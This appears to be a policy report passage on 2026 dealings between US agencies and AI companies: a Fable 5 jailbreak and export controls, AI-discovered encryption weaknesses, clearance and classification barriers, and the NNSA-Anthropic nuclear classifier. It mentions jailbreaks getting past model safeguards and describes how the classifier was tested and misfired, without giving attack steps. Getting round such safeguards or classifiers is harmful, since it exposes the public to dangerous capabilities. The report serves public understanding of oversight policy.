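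Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, send them its threat reports before publication and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The scale's four criteria closely resemble those the Frontier Model Forum published in November, and Amazon's technique would have scored near the bottom for capability gained. Anthropic announced no matching commitment from the government, such as a promise to put its evidence in writing or consult CAISI before acting.

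### How voluntary is the testing?

Under the order, a developer may decline to take part and still release its model. But RUSI observes that the events of June were a reminder that the government can command what companies have been offering voluntarily. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI may have agreed that caution was sensible, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick described the process in terms that sounded much like licensing, writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

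On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) made a stronger claim in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". If companies needed the government's consent to release those models, the government has been running the kind of preclearance that the order does not authorise.

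VandeHei's report does not establish that, because it does not name the models, the sources or the legal power involved. "Pulled back" might refer to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which were already public knowledge. "Rejected" would be new information, but it could cover anything from a formal ban to a private warning that persuaded a company to wait. Companies sometimes report bad news to the government themselves. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had told the NSA and CAISI about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption.

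The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is not strong evidence that companies are forced to let officials test their models, because the dispute was about what the armed forces could do with a model, and Anthropic allowed testing throughout. Still, other developers saw how the administration treated a company that refused to give it what it wanted. RUSI adds that without a common standard each company has to bargain alone, and that a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage.

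The government has a good case for early access to models and for some power to stop a release, partly because the company selling a model should not be the only judge of its risk. The first version of Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release and initially shared it with about 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence. Fable 5 had similar abilities, and only its safeguards kept users from them. If an official hears three days after the launch that someone has got past those safeguards, the official has to decide what to do before anyone knows how serious the breach is. Pausing the model by mistake costs the company a few weeks of business, but if criminals have already used it to find ways into hospitals or power grids, withdrawing it will not take that knowledge away from them.

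Officials also need testers who understand hacking. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that it isn't the only one, but few people would dispute that the NSA knows more about breaking into computers than CAISI does.

Export controls were nevertheless a strange way to deal with a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's own foreign engineers could not. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the order. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The framework was still two months from completion in June, and officials may handle the next dispute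 better now that it exists. But they haven't published it, so companies can't see how they would do so.

### The Clayton task force

On 4 October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The week before, AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

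Part of the group's job is to fix the problem exposed in June. It will review how agencies find out about AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend ways to improve the government's response, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its full report is due within 120 days of the group's creation, or by around the start of February 2027, and will also recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI.

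VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies. Clayton is well placed to get those agencies to share intelligence with a company, whereas the Commerce Department could only ask them to. But none of the four leaders is an outside scientist or comes from CISA or Commerce, where CAISI has the longest experience of testing these models.

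The task force's charter calls for improvements under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The task force can therefore recommend that officials check a reported jailbreak with CAISI and the developer before they act. Congress would have to legislate to create the statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June.

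## How did AI companies and the NSA handle the encryption discoveries of 2026?

The encryption case began with companies reporting their own discoveries, whereas in the June dispute over Fable 5 officials had acted on one company's report about another company's product. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. This stayed secret until the first days of December, when officials, companies and journalists told the public that it was urgent to replace old encryption, that there was no immediate threat, and that the NSA had asked two of the companies to stop the research.

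Broken encryption is very unlikely to end civilisation, but someone who discovers a way to make a dangerous pathogen would face the same problem of warning the people who can prepare without helping those who would use the discovery.

### Two sets of discoveries

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in any useful time. Large quantum computers, which are still in development, could solve some of them, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different problems.

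On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum systems. One described a faster way for a future quantum computer to attack certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the main US post-quantum standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems. NIST, which issues the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

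The other discoveries, which are still secret, concern encryption that people use now. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

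Anthropic seems to have decided what to publish based on whether anyone depended on the system. In July it had openly described two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature system, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

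### From private reports to public warnings

Some weeks before December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

On Wednesday 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency's guidance was to find and remove several older methods, including some widely used to secure websites, and to isolate and monitor anything that could not be fixed at once.

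In a separate statement that day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but did not consider the discoveries "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call to upgrade.

The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and has to start well before an attack becomes practical. But one was written for the operators of military networks and the other for everyone, and neither named the weaknesses. Many people had also just heard about the lattice papers and could easily assume they had caused the alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. The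 experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

On Thursday the New York Times revealed the request for a pause. By Saturday the government and the companies were coordinating their statements. The White House circulated a joint statement from the companies and one from Clayton, the intelligence director. Clayton wrote that the companies must act responsibly and that their cooperation with the government was essential. An unnamed official said, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

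It is still unclear whether anyone paused. VandeHei also reported the request but could not establish whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement announced no pause, and an AFP story carried by Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), concluded that testing was apparently continuing. AFP based this on a line about slowing research, which it quoted as the companies' own view, but in the full statement the companies attribute that view to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They do write in the present tense about testing their models' cryptographic abilities, though a small team working with the NSA could be doing that.

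### What the months of secrecy cost

The early reports gave the government time to prepare and let the companies start protecting themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, instead of several years from now. Hospitals and banks had no such head start. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the government's own move, but most organisations first heard about the new weaknesses in December.

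That delay matters because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting it. As an invented example, suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, changing its encryption takes three years, and an attack becomes practical in eight. A spy who copied any record the hospital sent before the change could read it while it was still sensitive. If the hospital starts four months later because nobody warned it, another four months of records are exposed.

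An earlier public warning would have carried its own risk, because researchers have more reason to look for a weakness once they know it exists, and hostile governments would have started looking sooner. Outsiders can't weigh that risk against the delay, or check the companies' claim to have reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected and that all three welcomed it, so the agency does not seem to have been causing the delay at the end.

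The secrecy also limited outside checking. Anyone could read the lattice papers, and outside experts assessed them almost immediately, but the public has to rely on the word of the companies and officials about the unpublished weaknesses. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid". The article calls this independent confirmation, but British and American agencies work closely together, and Whitehouse's remark does not show whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the American assessment.

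The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could verify the July attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovered the keys. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster, like the one on AES, is harder to check. A computer can check the proof, but a human expert still has to make sure that the theorem means what its authors think it means. If the secret weaknesses are also this hard to check, a small group could overestimate or underestimate how serious they are.

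Green was nonetheless optimistic about AI codebreaking in July, arguing that there could hardly be a better time to discover which encryption proposals were weak, since the world was choosing its next generation of encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a strong argument for publishing attacks on systems like HAWK, whose loss would affect few people, but a weaker one for publishing attacks on encryption that billions of people use and that will take years to replace.

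### Theft or rediscovery

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, and points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. The fear is reasonable, because a stolen method would save a foreign agency the research and the owners might not know about the theft. Stopping the research would leave less to steal, and keeping it to a small team would give a spy fewer people to recruit.

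Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supported careful disclosure but warned against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause does not stop a foreign researcher from finding the same weakness independently, and leaves defenders knowing less about what that researcher might find next.

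The joint statement gives her some support. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses, apparently within a short time, which suggests that a third group with a similar model could do the same. But they haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, and both had models that few others could match. If foreign developers are many months behind, theft is the more urgent danger until they catch up, and that time is worth using to replace the old encryption.

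Goldwasser and the NSA disagree more about whether to stop looking for weaknesses than about secrecy. Having a small, well-guarded team continue the search would fit her argument for careful disclosure, and it is close to what the NSA reportedly proposed for any further work. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

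A complete halt would be harder to defend. The companies test models partly to learn what customers could do with them, and a developer that stopped testing might release a model able to find the same weaknesses for anyone who asked.

### An agency that makes and breaks codes

The NSA both breaks codes and protects the government's secret systems, so a company that reports a weakness to it informs an expert defender that might also want to exploit the weakness. If researchers had to coordinate all further work with the NSA, the agency would also learn of new attacks before almost anyone else.

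The same conflict arose in the 1970s, when the NSA helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. IBM's researchers had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed the cipher to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret, as its cryptographer Don Coppersmith disclosed in 1994. Publication would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, after it had been secret for about 16 years.

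That work made IBM's cipher stronger, but the NSA also wanted a shorter key. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try.

A later case did more damage to the agency's reputation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had promoted a flawed random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and got it into a NIST standard. Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess, but anyone with the right secret could predict this generator's output. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), a partisan but detailed account, recounts a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products.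 RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014.

The House of Representatives voted 383 to 43 in June 2015 to stop NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA or the CIA on altering cryptographic standards. The provision never became law. Its sponsor, the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, predicted on 5 December 2026 that AI would inevitably find the government's secret back doors, if it hadn't already.

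There is no evidence that anyone planted the weaknesses found in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The NSA could still have known about some of them beforehand, as it had known about differential cryptanalysis.

The agency's call for upgrades in December is better evidence of its priorities, because it would have had no reason to urge anyone to upgrade if it had wanted only to exploit the weaknesses. It could still benefit from both defending and spying, though, because foreign networks that upgrade slowly would remain open to it for years.

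### Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

The US government handles this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and recommends whether to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat alerts other agencies within one working day, and they then have five working days to respond. If the agencies can't reach a consensus, an interagency board votes. Its members include the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, as well as the CIA and the Pentagon.

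The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, whether users would install a fix, and how useful the flaw is to intelligence agencies and police. Under the charter, disclosure is expected to be the right choice in the vast majority of cases. In the first official count to become public, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year but did not say how many it had kept secret.

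The danger of theft that worried officials in 2026 applies to the NSA's files as well as the companies'. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it for more than five years, the Washington Post reported in 2017. It warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Hackers then built the tool into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals.

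The process is a poor fit for the AI companies' discoveries. It governs what officials do with a flaw, but Anthropic and OpenAI could have published theirs without asking the government. A weakness in the mathematics also has no single owner who can send out a patch, as a software maker can, so thousands of organisations have to replace the encryption themselves. Under the charter, agreements with private partners may also restrict what the government can disclose. If the NSA received the findings under a confidentiality agreement, the board might have had little left to decide. It is not publicly known whether officials used the process.

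### The NSA's earlier attempt at voluntary review

The NSA had tried before to get civilian researchers to consult it. In the late 1970s, academics were publishing new kinds of encryption that the agency did not control. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing in a private capacity, warned a professional society that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests.

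Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept, and asked the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, to convene a study group. The Public Cryptography Study Group was formed in 1980. Its members came mostly from universities and scientific societies, and the NSA's top lawyer took part. In February 1981, after considering compulsory review, the group recommended a trial of voluntary review instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would point out anything it thought dangerous and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, and the NSA's director would appoint only two of its members. Authors could still publish even if the committee advised against it.

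Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and would harm research. Some researchers submitted papers, and the agency objected to few of them. Many others ignored the scheme, and it faded as cryptography became an international field with its own conferences and journals.

A 1989 case shows how little a request not to publish could achieve by then. Xerox gave the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle and decided not to publish it after the agency objected. Someone who had received a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

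Findings like these are easier to keep secret in 2026 than they were in 1981, because only a few companies have the models that made the discoveries, and those companies have commercial reasons to guard their methods. But researchers in 1981 could appeal to a committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. As far as is publicly known, AI companies have no similar way to appeal a request to pause.

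## What does secrecy keep from being shared?

In 2026 AI companies could decide what to tell the NSA about encryption. The agency was far less free to answer, because most of the engineers who could have used its secrets weren't allowed to see them. Some of these secrecy rules protect lives, while others remain mainly because nobody has fixed them.

### Protecting the source

An adversary who sees what the United States knows can sometimes work out how it got the information. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024) reports former intelligence officials' warning that the adversary may then arrest or harm the source, or feed it false information.

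A company can expose an intelligence source by acting on a warning. Suppose only five members of a hostile group know which AI accounts the group uses for its research, and one of the five is an informant. An agency passes the account names to the AI company, which closes them the next day, leaving the group with five suspects. If the company waits a month and closes the accounts along with several hundred others, the group learns much less, but it has had another month to use the model.

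So agencies have good reason to withhold some warnings, and CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share. But agencies also classify a great deal that would endanger nobody if it were shared. Pfaff, of the intelligence agencies' university, and Ripley, of ODNI, admit that every officer has classified an email inviting a colleague to lunch. Some agencies publish their finished reports only on Top Secret systems, so partners with a Secret clearance can't read them. Pfaff and Ripley cite an estimate that overclassification costs $18 billion a year.

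### Eight months for a clearance

Defence contractor employees who apply for a first Top Secret clearance wait 243 days on average, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, the background investigation takes 97, and deciding whether the findings justify access takes another 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. With the average wait for a Top Secret clearance, an engineer who applied when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 would get an answer in February 2027, seven months after the government lifted its controls on the model.

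It is hard to tell whether the wait is getting longer. GAO found that average times for first Top Secret clearances lengthened between the 2022 and 2025 financial years, but it had also found that much of the data reported between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, officials used to report only the fastest 90% of cases, which averaged 206 days in early 2025 against a goal of 114. The 243-day figure covers every case, so comparing the two exaggerates any increase in the wait.

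The investigations themselves have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that investigations for the most sensitive government and contractor posts took an average of 82 days in the spring quarter, down from 108 the quarter before. But the backlog grew, and the whole process still took much longer than its 75-day target.

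Clearance delays also leave the government short of people to receive warnings. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

The government can grant access faster when it wants to. In January 2025 President Trump authorised temporary Top Secret access for new White House staff, for up to six months, while investigators did the normal checks. The danger is that the checks never happen. One aide reportedly worked at the White House for more than a year before completing the process.

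A company needs its own clearance before it can handle classified material. National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains that a government office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs access for a specific contract. Officials then examine the company's owners for foreign influence. So a small AI developer that finds something alarming, but sells nothing secret to the government, can't start the process itself.

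Intelligence from the most closely guarded sources is kept in separate compartments, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval for each one. At a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, an industry representative complained that efforts to speed up this approval had made no progress for over a year.

### Foreign researchers and secure rooms

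Only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. In rare cases officials can give a foreigner with unusual and urgently needed skills limited access, but not to Top Secret material. The citizenship rule excludes much of the AI workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at a leading 2022 AI conference and found that, among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of the foreign graduates have since become citizens, so the rule does not exclude all of them.

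A company that receives a secret warning may therefore have to keep it from the engineer best able to act on it. Hersman thinks it is neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive intelligence widely through companies with many foreign staff, and expects a small core of cleared experts to do most of the work. Those experts would still have to get their colleagues to change a model without telling them why.

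They would also need approved rooms for reading classified documents and separate, protected computer systems for storing them. Testing an AI model against secret data is harder, because the government won't put the data on the company's ordinary servers and the company doesn't want its model's weights to leave them. Unless one side relents, they need a secure site with enough specialised chips to run a frontier model. Hersman lists classified computing among the things existing bodies can't provide, but doesn't say how large the shortage is.

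### When telling a colleague is an export

Export-control law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an American who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States has exported it to that colleague's country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009, partly for letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from a military drone project.

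Suppose an AI company's biologist finds that a model can improve the production of a nerve agent. Telling American officials is not in itself an export. The legal risk arises if the biologist first asks a foreign colleague to check the result, or if the company later warns a rival with foreign staff or the UK AI Security Institute. Hersman warns of civil and criminal liability but doesn't identify a company that has withheld a finding for this reason.

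Other countries have similar laws. In 2012 the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised bird flu paper to *Science*.

The Commerce Department's rules largely exempt information that anyone can freely obtain. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that a company publish its finding or keep it secret rather than tell only the few people who need to know, even though publication and secrecy are the two worst choices for a dangerous finding.

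### Secret from creation

Information about nuclear weapons is an exception to the usual classification rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts all data on the design, manufacture or use of these weapons, and on producing the special nuclear material in them, in a category called Restricted Data. The data are secret from the moment someone creates them, even if that person is a private citizen working from library books, and stay secret until officials release them.

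The government tested this power in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to secrets and had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allowed the law to be used this way.

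An AI developer could end up in Morland's position without intending to. If a tester asks its model for a nuclear weapon design and the model works out a good one from public physics, the company's servers may hold Restricted Data. The tester probably can't tell whether the design is good, and an official who knows can't confirm it to someone without clearance. The company might reasonably decide not to ask the model at all.

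Biology has no such law, so a scientist who works out how to make a virus more dangerous can usually discuss it freely. This makes it easier to send warnings, but also to spread dangerous methods.

### The case for open research

The classic American defence of open science is *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication accounted for very little of it. It argued that staying ahead would make the country safer than hiding its research, because secrecy would also slow its own scientists.

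Corson's panel accepted limits on unclassified university research only in narrow areas that met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to practical use and have direct military applications. Sharing the work had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. The United States also had to be the only source, or the other countries with the information had to guard it equally well.

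President Reagan made the general principle policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which protects fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish. Under the same directive, the bird flu board had no way to limit a paper's readers short of classifying it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, and in 2019 JASON urged the government to reaffirm it again.

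The directive still protects a university laboratory with a federal grant. It does little for frontier AI, because it concerns federally funded work and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research. Companies keep most secrets about frontier models for commercial reasons.

Corson's four conditions have aged better than the directive. The unpublished encryption weaknesses of 2026 arguably meet all of them, since few companies could have found them and a foreign agency could use them to read messages. An academic paper on a well-known way of training models would not meet the last condition. But the panel mainly argued from the case of a rival state, which the United States could outpace. A lead in biology helps less against a small group with a contagious pathogen, because making a vaccine for everyone takes much longer than releasing a virus.

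### A target for spies, and a refuge for mistakes

A channel that gathers dangerous findings in one place makes them easier for spies to find. The security clearance system has the same weakness. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances, families and foreign contacts.

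Foreign parties also target people with clearances. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* reports about 2,900 incidents in the 2025 financial year of foreign parties seeking sensitive information or technology from companies with clearances. Cleared experts were the main target in 28% of them. Getting a clearance therefore makes an AI engineer more interesting to foreign spies, who were already interested in the employer. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that describes a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. In a filing to investors, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs there.

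Classified computers are also vulnerable. In a test with US intelligence agencies, Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to an Associated Press story published by NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the model had broken into almost all of the classified systems. An unnamed official was more cautious, saying that Mythos had found flaws but could not necessarily have exploited them in that time.

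The usual defence is to divide secrets into compartments, so that one spy or break-in exposes only some of them. But the channel exists to combine signals that mean little separately. If the analyst who sees the suspicious purchases can't also see the suspicious prompts, the channel is safer but loses most of its value.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Before the Iraq war, the CIA concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists in enrichment centrifuges thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets. A public paper in October 2002 mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. After the invasion, inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Scientists outside government could have given the disagreement more weight if they had known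 who was on each side.

CSET warns that too much secrecy about AI could also cause international mistrust and misunderstanding. A foreign government that hears only that the NSA is studying a powerful model may assume the worst and speed up its own AI work.

### Tear lines, briefings and liaison staff

Agencies can share part of a secret in several ways. The biggest recent success was the release of intelligence about Russia's plans before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Pfaff and Ripley report that companies and allies used the warnings to prepare evacuation routes, find other suppliers and strengthen their cyber defences, and that the agencies still protected their sources.

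The conditions were unusually good because commercial satellites showed Russian troops gathering near the border, so outsiders could check part of the story, and within weeks everyone could see whether the rest was true. A warning that some group may be two years from a usable pathogen can't be checked in either way. If agencies issue several such warnings and nothing happens, people may stop listening even if every warning was justified.

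Pfaff and Ripley suggest releasing an agency's main judgments with their most important caveats and withholding the raw reports. A tear line does much the same for a smaller audience. It works well for an instruction such as "block this address", which the recipient can follow without knowing the reason, but less well when the recipient has to weigh the evidence. An AI company deciding whether to delay a model by three months would want to know whether the warning came from one informant or five intercepted conversations, but the agency has usually removed that information.

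US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people whom someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. Pfaff and Ripley cite a RAND proposal to extend this duty to non-violent threats against companies, such as cyberattacks and theft of intellectual property. Agencies would then have to give some warnings that they can now choose to withhold, though they would presumably still withhold a warning that endangered a source.

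A one-time briefing can reach people who will never hold a full clearance. In 2013 a senior FBI official, Richard McFeely, described giving temporary clearances to scores of bank executives so the bureau could tell them who was behind a long series of attacks on their websites. The executives learned more than they would have from a tear line, and within a day instead of eight months. But they could not repeat the secret part to their engineers, and the briefing would go out of date as the attackers changed their methods.

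Liaison staff can keep up with a changing threat. Hersman proposes that companies and agencies lend each other staff, much as military reservists move between civilian and government jobs. A cleared employee who knows both the intelligence and the model can ask better questions, as MEDEA's scientists did when they picked targets for the satellites. AI companies have been hiring former intelligence officers, but mostly to protect themselves from spies. These hires have useful contacts, but the contacts are personal and are lost when they change jobs.

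### Sharing the test: the nuclear classifier

An agency can also turn its secret into a test and share the test instead. When CAISI and the national laboratories test a model against classified data, the company can learn its score without seeing the questions. Anthropic and the NNSA, which maintains US nuclear warheads, went further and built a tool that Anthropic could run itself.

NNSA and Anthropic began their partnership in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list was at a classification level that allowed NNSA to share it with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

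Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't hand over its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether they were right. The two sides repeated this several times.

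The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the roughly 220 harmful ones.

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of flagging none of the 80. Real traffic also contains far more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If 100,000 people asked innocent nuclear questions and ten were trying to build a weapon, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

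False alarms appeared once Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of its real traffic. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations at once, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, but their prompts were deliberately alarming.

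The test prompts grew out of the NNSA's examples, so a high score mainly shows that the classifier learned to apply the agency's list of indicators, and leaves open whether the list is right. Someone who splits a project into dull engineering questions might match none of the indicators. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists supports such partnerships but points out that secrecy requires a lot of trust in whoever decides what goes into the classifier, according to Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of interviews by Wired.

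Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That is a fair objection to any claim that the classifier prevents a nuclear attack, and neither partner has disclosed how much the model could help someone build a weapon. But a model might still help by assembling public information or solving ordinary engineering problems. The classifier could also help identify users who want a weapon, which is useful even if the model couldn't help them build one.

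Anthropic planned to share the approach with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum. Then its dispute with the Pentagon extended to its nuclear work. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* in early 2026 that the Energy Department, which oversees the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The company can run the classifier without the NNSA, but it would need the agency to tell it when the list should change.

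### What better administration could fix

Much of the delay comes from staffing and priorities. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, and 126 of those pass after the investigators have finished, while officials decide. If they decided in 30 days, the total would fall to 147. Money would buy secure rooms and computers, and a rule change could let an agency sponsor a company because the company faces a threat, even if it has no classified contract. Congress could protect companies that report weapons-related findings to a named office, as Hersman proposes, without weakening export controls on anyone else.

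The limits on foreign staff could be only partly lifted. Investigators can't easily check someone's past in a country that won't cooperate, and a hostile government can threaten relatives who still live there. These problems justify caution about particular people and countries, but not treating a Canadian engineer like one from a hostile state.

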